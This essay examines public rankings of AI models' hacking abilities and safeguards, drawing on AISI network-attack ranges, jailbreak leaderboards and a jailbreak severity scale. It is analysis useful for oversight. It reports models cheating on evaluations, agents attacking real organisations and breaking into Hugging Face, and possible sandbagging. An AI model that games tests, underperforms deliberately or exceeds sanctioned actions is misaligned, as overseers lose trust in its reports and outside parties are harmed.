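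One test used 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from 18 that need only a technical background to eight that usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

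The open models looked weaker on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, where each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. AISI trusted the short tasks more because it had many of them and only a few simulated networks.

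A lower-ranked model can be much cheaper to run. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker who needs only moderate skill might therefore prefer V4-Pro.

The developers of the open models could fairly have objected to the ranking. AISI admitted that it had probably underestimated their models slightly, because it hadn't looked for the prompts and tools that suited them best. Cheating by models could also distort any company's position. In the same month, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and a tester who misses some of the cheating could rank the models in the wrong order.

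The results also help explain why DeepSeek and Z.ai say so little about dangerous capabilities. AISI found both companies' models months behind the leaders, so neither company seems to have been hiding from regulators a model that was among the world's best at hacking. Two companies are a small sample, though.

### Kimi K3 and its unnamed rivals

UK AISI and CAISI issued their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released the model and before the company published the weights. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a simulated multi-step attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had completed it in seven and six.

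The institutes also ran ExploitBench, using 41 flaws from the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

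The institutes placed all the models on one scale so they could compare models that had taken different tests. Every 400 points on the scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher should have ten-to-one odds, or about a 91% chance. The scale comes close to a general ranking of hacking ability, but Kimi K3's place on it is uncertain because the institutes had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone.

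The text of the assessment names Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 but refers to their rivals only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Readers learn that Moonshot is behind, but not whether Anthropic or OpenAI is ahead of the other. This suits the American companies, which share credit for a national lead without any of them being singled out as the most dangerous.

The pooling more likely reflects interest in how China compares with the United States than a wish to spare companies whose cooperation the institutes need, since AISI named Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own comparison that month. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, cited the assessment as evidence that America still led in frontier AI. Outside testers have interests too, and a government may care more about ranking countries than companies.

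### Zero Energy

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes how three OpenAI models attacked the simulated network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin reports that AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built the network, that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, and that the work took five months.

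| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which many headlines cited, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

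The success rates can't distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost do, and both matter to an attacker. A model that succeeds only 78% of the time would still succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time (0.78¹²). The first time AISI used Zero Energy, it reached its limit as a measure of how often OpenAI's best models succeed. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

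Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and no security team was watching the network. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways to break in but also less to search. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

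The most important caveat is that a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI therefore treats the runs as if an attacker had already gained a foothold. The result is strong evidence that the Astra models can take over a well-secured network from the inside, and weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two skills separately in the next version.

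The result still isn't reassuring. Zero Energy had no planted weakness, so the models had to find their own route. AISI observed them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools, which it hadn't seen in its ranges before. AISI considers the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

A ranking across companies would need rivals' results as well. AISI's separate December report on Kimi K3.1 Pro gives results for two rival models, Kimi and Claude Mythos 5, neither of which finished the range. The Astra models are newer than Mythos 5, which came out in June, so their results don't show that OpenAI is far ahead of Anthropic. OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, also failed to finish. A fair comparison would use a newer Anthropic model, such as Mythos 5.2. When the leading model changes every few months, a table of whichever models a tester has tested will partly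 reflect when each was released.

### Two private rankings

Companies that don't build frontier models also publish rankings. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that does a lot of security work for the government, ranks models by how well they attack. For Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the firm tested 18 models and combined two scores into what it calls the Cyber Weapon Index:

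CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

VRS, the Vulnerability Research Score, measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. An easy version has planted flaws in a small piece of a program, while a hard one requires finding unknown flaws in a much larger piece. KCAS, the Kill Chain Attainment Score, measures how far the model gets through seven stages of an attack on a live company-style network, from scouting to full control. The model attempts the attack both with and without login details. Booz Allen took the scores from the network's logs, so a model couldn't gain points by falsely claiming success.

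Claude Mythos came first with an index score of 80, based on 74 on VRS and 86 on KCAS. In the Chinese trade press, CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) gives 49 for xAI's Grok-4.5, 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 for Claude Sonnet. Of the 18 models, 17 got into the network, but Booz Allen concluded that only Mythos could carry out the whole attack on its own. An addendum with newer models has since replaced some of these rankings.

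The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Booz Allen then gave the 15th-ranked model an attack harness (software that connects a model to hacking tools and organises its work), and that the model matched the leader. The model was apparently Claude Sonnet, which CBINEWS says performed comparably to Mythos with a harness. The harness didn't change the model itself, so elicitation can matter more than the differences a ranking is supposed to measure.

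The index also fits poorly with AISI's findings. GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on AISI's hacking tests in the spring, yet GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored 34 points below Claude Mythos on the index. The two testers used different tasks and may have used different versions of Mythos. Refusals could also explain part of the gap.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks models mainly by how well their safeguards hold and how they behave. The company, which specialises in AI safety testing, has published reports on 78 models and keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. In most of the results it displays prominently, a lower number is better. For example, its chemical and biological tests measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, and another test measures how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks.

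| Model | Chemical weapons: jailbreaks that succeed | Biological weapons: jailbreaks that succeed | Tasks on which the model cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the best figures of the three, although it is also the model that took over Zero Energy in every run.

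Small percentages can also be misleading, because attackers rarely stop after one attempt. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would break Astra's chemical safeguards about half the time and Gemini 4 Neon's about 95% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and some requests are easier than others. But a persistent attacker would still narrow the gap between the two models.

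Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break the models' safeguards. In November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times. Attempts succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%) and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). The models' names are hidden during the contest but appear in the published results. AISI did nearly the reverse in May 2024. Anonymity can keep participants from favouring or targeting a company during a test, but after the test it protects only the company.

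### How developers have reacted

OpenAI has advertised a high ranking on an outsider's hacking test. In July 2026 the company and its president promoted GPT-5.6 Sol's result on The Last Ones as state of the art, next to a link to a security product. A government had built the test to warn of danger, so the result was more credible in an advertisement than a score OpenAI had given itself. But the lead may have been slim. In the joint assessment that month, the two most reliable models completed seven and six attempts out of ten, so a claim to be first by that measure would have depended on one run.

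OpenAI was more guarded about Zero Energy. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told The Guardian that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the company had then launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. OpenAI responded to the capability score by talking about safeguards and didn't dispute the score itself. It had little reason to, because it had already placed both GPT-6.2 models in its Critical tier on 17 November, and AISI said its results supported that rating. An outside result does less damage when the developer has already announced the same conclusion and can point to protections.

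No developer seems to have complained publicly, though one might have expected those that placed badly to criticize the test conditions, and Anthropic to object to coming first in something called a weapon index two months after the American government had suspended its models. This is weak evidence against the idea that developers fear being ranked, because a public complaint would draw more attention to the result, and a company could complain to the tester in private.

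### What developers still control

Gray Swan can rank safeguards without much help from developers because it wants to test the product they sell. AISI's hacking comparisons depend much more on the developers of closed models, who decide whether to supply a pre-release version or one without safeguards. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, days before the launch. If OpenAI had refused, AISI would have had to wait for the public version and try to get past its protections. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

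Developers of open-weight models have little control over whether and how outsiders rank them, because anyone can test the models and publish scores. AISI said in July that it would test Kimi K3 alongside the other open models as soon as Moonshot released the weights. In AISI's earlier tests of V4-Pro, the model sometimes refused a task, and AISI asked again a few times. In AISI's open-weight comparisons, this lack of control has mainly affected Chinese developers.

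So far there is little sign that the closed developers punish unwelcome results by withdrawing access. In the summer of 2026 AISI investigated 122 runs of a hacking challenge and found that in ten of them AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. It attributed 17 of these actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Yet OpenAI gave AISI a model to test before release in November, and AISI's December comparison included Mythos 5 with its safeguards off.

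Governments can also pressure developers not to refuse tests. Anthropic promised American testers more early access as part of the agreement that ended the June export controls. But developers may still exert control in ways outsiders can't see. A company might decline a test the public didn't know was under discussion, or a tester that depends on future access might choose milder wording.

Access can affect the choice of comparison too. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra only with GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that success on its hard challenges rose from 17% with Sol to 39% with Astra. To test a rival company's model without safeguards, Irregular would also have needed that company's consent, so one company's refusal can prevent a ranking.

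Even a developer that grants full access may care about what the tester publishes. Testers and researchers have used or proposed a wide range of terms:

| What the public receives | Example | Can readers rank the companies? |
|---|---|---|
| A trend across many models, with no names | AISI's report of December 2025 | No |
| Separate scores under code names | AISI's post of May 2024 | Only the models, without knowing whose they are |
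| An independent body's statement that the testing was sound | The proposal by McCaslin and colleagues | No, unless scores come with it |
| Selected results in the developer's own system card | AISI's results for GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's card | Only if rivals' cards use the same test |
| A named result from the tester | AISI on Zero Energy | Only once it has tested several companies |
| Named results for several companies on one test | AISI on open and closed models | Yes, if the conditions match |

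The more protective terms may persuade a developer to show a tester more, but a ranking doesn't require publishing the dangerous details. The conditions readers need to compare scores, such as the computing limit, don't reveal how to carry out an attack. AISI publishes most of these conditions for its hacking ranges but keeps the networks themselves private.

If developers can approve publication after seeing their scores, readers will get a selection of results that suits the developers. A developer that has to agree to the terms before the test accepts the risk of a bad result, because it decides whether to take part before it knows its rank.

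## Are there good reasons to refuse a ranking?

A developer may decline to take part in a ranking because it believes that the ranking would be wrong or that publishing it would do harm. Its refusal doesn't necessarily mean that it is hiding from its customers or regulators.

No leading developer seems to have published a general case against comparing companies' dangerous capability scores. The closest is a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum wrote in April 2025 that inconsistent testing complicates comparisons "unless they are carefully standardized", a condition the companies could meet. In June, its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) added that common practices might help in choosing baselines, and that members were developing standardised ways to assess capabilities.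 The Forum's *Publications* page lists publications on thresholds, taxonomies and reporting tiers up to July 2026, but no title suggests a comparison of the members' own models.

The members have agreed to share information with one another about threats, vulnerabilities and "capability advances", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The agreement is narrow and needn't cover test scores, but it may give competitors information that customers don't get.

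OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "harmonized frameworks" for transparency and for stronger public institutions to test models before release. Both would make it easier to rank companies, so a company determined to avoid rankings would have little reason to ask for them. But a policy proposal places no burden on a developer until a government adopts it.

### Scores move with the computing budget

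The Forum is right that testing conditions matter. In July 2026 AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect of one condition, test-time compute, the computing power a model may use while it works on a task. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every model at 10 million would have reported that none of them could do it.

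AISI also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from roughly two hours to 14. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* gives 12 hours as the length of AISI's longest task, so the 14-hour estimate may be partly an extrapolation.

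A larger budget can change a ranking because newer models gained more from it than older ones. Suppose a hypothetical Model A solves 50% of tasks on a small budget and 55% on a large one, while Model B solves 45% and 70%. Model A leads on the small budget and Model B on the large one, so each developer can truthfully claim that its model is ahead.

The effect also depends on the test. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared six models at the budgets that published evaluations typically use and at larger ones:

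| Test | Typical published budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (programming) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
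| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Larger budgets raised scores on the programming tests only a little because the usual budgets were already large. On the mathematics test, the gain varied among models by about as much as the average gain. None of these tests measures a dangerous skill, but hacking scores seem to respond to larger budgets more as the mathematics scores did. All ten models tested on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

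Two testers with the same questions and the same budget can still get different results. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers added about 9 points without feedback, and 25 when the tester told them whether each answer was right.

The best reply is to publish these conditions and keep them the same for every model. AISI recommends reporting a curve that shows how the score rises with the budget. Readers could then see whether the models change order as the budget grows, and whether their scores have stopped rising. On The Last Ones, two of the five models levelled off within 100 million tokens, so a large enough budget can sometimes show where a model's score stops rising.

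AISI has explained that testers originally capped budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable. But cost is a weak excuse for a large developer. A full run of The Last Ones cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. At that price, testing ten models ten times each would cost $8,500, plus staff time.

Prompts and tools are harder to standardise, because a set that suits one company's model may hold back another's. A tester could publish two results, one using a standard set and one using a set chosen by each developer. The first would compare the models more fairly, and the second would be closer to what a skilled attacker could achieve.

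Unequal test conditions are a reason to improve a ranking, or to reject a careless one. They also make developers' comparisons with competitors in advertisements misleading. OpenAI has published Anthropic's CyberGym score next to its own, so it can hardly argue that hacking scores are impossible to compare.

### Publication can help attackers or spoil the test

If a tester publishes its questions, they may end up in the next model's training data. If it publishes successful attacks, criminals can copy them. Outside testers guard against both dangers. In *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, Irregular keeps the design of its hacking challenges private, and its chart averages the results of the leading models instead of naming them. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) withheld their attack prompts, templates and code from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*.

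But a ranking doesn't have to include any of that. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private and still publishes results for each named model. Readers then have to trust the tester, which is a drawback. Maple and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping their evidence so that authorised auditors and trusted researchers can review it.

It is harder to decide whether to publish names. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ranked the safeguards of four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), less than $300 was enough to break the safeguards of either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. An attacker can learn from this which models to try. But an attacker with $300 could have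 found this out without the ranking, whereas few customers would ever run such a test. Before publishing, a tester can also warn the developer and give it time to repair the safeguards.

A developer can't repair or recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Suppose a tester found that one such model was much better than the others at helping novices grow a dangerous virus. Naming it would direct attackers to it and benefit hardly any customers. Attackers might guess which model it was by choosing the strongest general model, since Ren and colleagues found that hazardous knowledge mostly followed general ability. But they would sometimes guess wrong, and the tester shouldn't correct them.

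This seems to require only keeping the names from the public, perhaps permanently. The developer would still have no reason to refuse the test, because the tester could give the results to governments.

### Competing for the wrong score

A ranking might encourage developers to build more dangerous models to come first. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) describes a similar risk in disclosing information about models that companies use in their own research. If a company revealed that it had moved much more computing power to internal work, its competitors might feel they had to speed up too. The paper proposes that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

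AI companies are already racing to improve their models' hacking abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise their scores, and an independent ranking would mainly make those advertisements more accurate. A top score on biological weapons would attract few customers, so a ranking is unlikely to start a race there.

The opposite worry is that developers will train their models to score low. Moonshot AI did something like this openly with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it lowered the score by making the model worse at writing exploits. If a ranking encouraged other developers to do the same, the public might well be safer, although defenders would lose a useful tool.

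Training a model to fail the test while keeping the skill would be much worse. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects refusals or "sandbagging", where the model deliberately underperforms. AISI has evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. There seems to be no public evidence that a leading developer has intentionally trained a model to sandbag.

The temptation to cheat doesn't depend on rankings, either. A developer already gains by scoring just below a threshold in its own safety framework, because crossing the threshold can delay a release, which a poor ranking rarely does. Developers can also prepare a model more easily for their own tests than for an outsider's private ones. If anything, the risk of cheating is a reason to prefer outside rankings to self-reported scores.

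Safeguard scores have a related problem. Maple and colleagues point out that a developer could train a model to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse anything written that way, even a harmless request. In their tests, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to disguised requests than to plain ones. Such training could explain this result, but the models may also have been robust or not have understood the disguised requests.

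Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index that partly solves this problem. The index gives models credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, so a developer can't reach the top by making its model refuse everything.

### A capable model may be well protected

Developers have the most obvious reason to object when a ranking leaves out their safeguards. A table that listed only the Zero Energy results would make GPT-6.2 Astra look like the most dangerous model for the public to use, even though Gray Swan found that its protections against chemical and biological misuse were better than Gemini 4 Neon's.

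The Frontier Model Forum makes a broader version of this objection, noting that benchmarks test isolated tasks and ignore obstacles outside the model, such as restricted access to hazardous materials. Someone who gets excellent advice about a pathogen still needs a laboratory. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that models with similar success rates may behave differently during a task, for example in how likely they are to take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

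All of this can go in additional columns. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis already rank safeguards, so a capability table could show at least one of their results beside each model's score. Their measures aren't interchangeable, because FAR.AI estimates the cost of a reliable jailbreak, Gray Swan gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and Artificial Analysis balances refusals against helpfulness.

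Merging capability and safeguards into one number would be a mistake, because safeguards matter a great deal against an ordinary user but not at all against someone who steals the model and removes them. Safeguard scores also need capability scores next to them, because a system that does nothing is, as Maple and colleagues put it, "vacuously safe".

The objection therefore holds against a table that ranks risk by capability alone. A developer that raises this objection should be willing to have its safeguards ranked too. xAI and Google DeepMind would have had more reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to worry about FAR.AI's July table of safeguards.

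### The comparisons that developers accept

In 2026, after the American government suspended Fable 5 over a bypass of its safeguards, Anthropic complained that the industry had no consistent way to judge jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working on a common scale for them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Anthropic then published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores a jailbreak on the four criteria Anthropic had already proposed, including how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The total gives a provisional level, which the grader may raise if it understates the danger but may not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the grading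 stops at CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it then, before any other tool could, would have received a high rating. Today every scanner detects it, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer would receive a rating of zero.

A grader using the scale has to know what other companies' models can do. Anthropic needs the same information to run Fable 5's safeguards, which aim to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. So developers already depend on at least rough comparisons of dangerous capabilities, even where they don't publish them.

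In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system along these lines. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws. It will probably be used as CVSS is, to grade individual flaws rather than to rank companies by security.

The jailbreak scale doesn't rank companies either. Readers could count each developer's severe jailbreaks, but that would make developers look worse for paying people to find them. Much also depends on who assigns the grade. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that the developers listen, but they dispute how severe a finding is and decide for themselves when to fix it. A shared scale would give both sides clearer terms for that argument but wouldn't resolve it.

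The MLCommons benchmark comes closer to a ranking. Maple and colleagues gave eight models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, first in plain form and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the disguised ones. The difference, 7.57 percentage points, is called the resilience gap. It averaged about 21 points for the three smallest models, which implies an average close to zero for the other five.

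Google DeepMind and Microsoft employees are among the benchmark's many co-authors, so the industry helped design it. But all eight models tested are open-weight, so the results don't rank the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. This may only be because the test is an early version, and Maple and colleagues plan to include a broader range of models in the next one. They also consulted industry partners before deciding what to publish. Consultation can prevent mistakes and the release of dangerous details, but readers can't easily tell whether it also softened the results.

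The American government planned to benchmark frontier models through a classified process, so the public wouldn't see how they compared. In early July, Axios reported that federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up the process, and that the Financial Times expected the standards sooner. At the time, leading developers were objecting to the government's largely improvised testing, which suggests they might welcome a regular procedure. Public reporting doesn't make clear whether the agencies met the deadline or which models they have tested.

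A classified benchmark lets the government learn which model is the best at hacking, while customers and the public learn nothing unless the developer tells them. That suits a developer that wants to cooperate with officials without alarming everyone else.

It could also make developers more willing to publish their scores. In the earlier example, the top scorer stayed silent to avoid the regulator's burden, K. If the regulator already knows the score, the developer bears K either way, earning 80g − K by publishing and 50g − K by staying silent. It should therefore publish if customers value the skill at all. This assumes that the secrecy rules let it publish its own results and that publicity brings no further trouble, such as lawsuits.

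Without a published ranking, the public loses a way to check the government. When officials suspended Anthropic's models in June but left OpenAI's alone, outsiders couldn't tell whether a difference in capability justified the different treatment. A classified ranking might have given officials a better basis for the decision, but it wouldn't have helped anyone else judge whether they had treated the two companies fairly.

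### When a developer can fairly refuse

A public ranking could direct attackers to a model that nobody can repair. Only this danger justifies withholding a ranking from the public altogether, and it applies mainly to biological and chemical weapons. Even then, a developer could take part in a confidential comparison. The other three objections are reasons to ask for equal budgets, private questions or a column for safeguards.

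A developer may also have a good reason to refuse a particular tester. Capability tests usually require a model without its safeguards, and such a model can do damage during the test. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, and AISI found that agents in its tests had acted against real people and organisations. On 1 October AISI described security improvements to its testing and acknowledged that work remained. Until a tester can reliably contain a model, a developer is right to withhold a version without safeguards, even if the tester would have ranked it favourably.

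A refusal is more convincing if the developer says what would change its mind. It could name the computing budget it considers fair, the details it wants kept secret and the security it expects from the tester. If a tester met those terms and was still refused, the developer's reasons would more likely be commercial or political.
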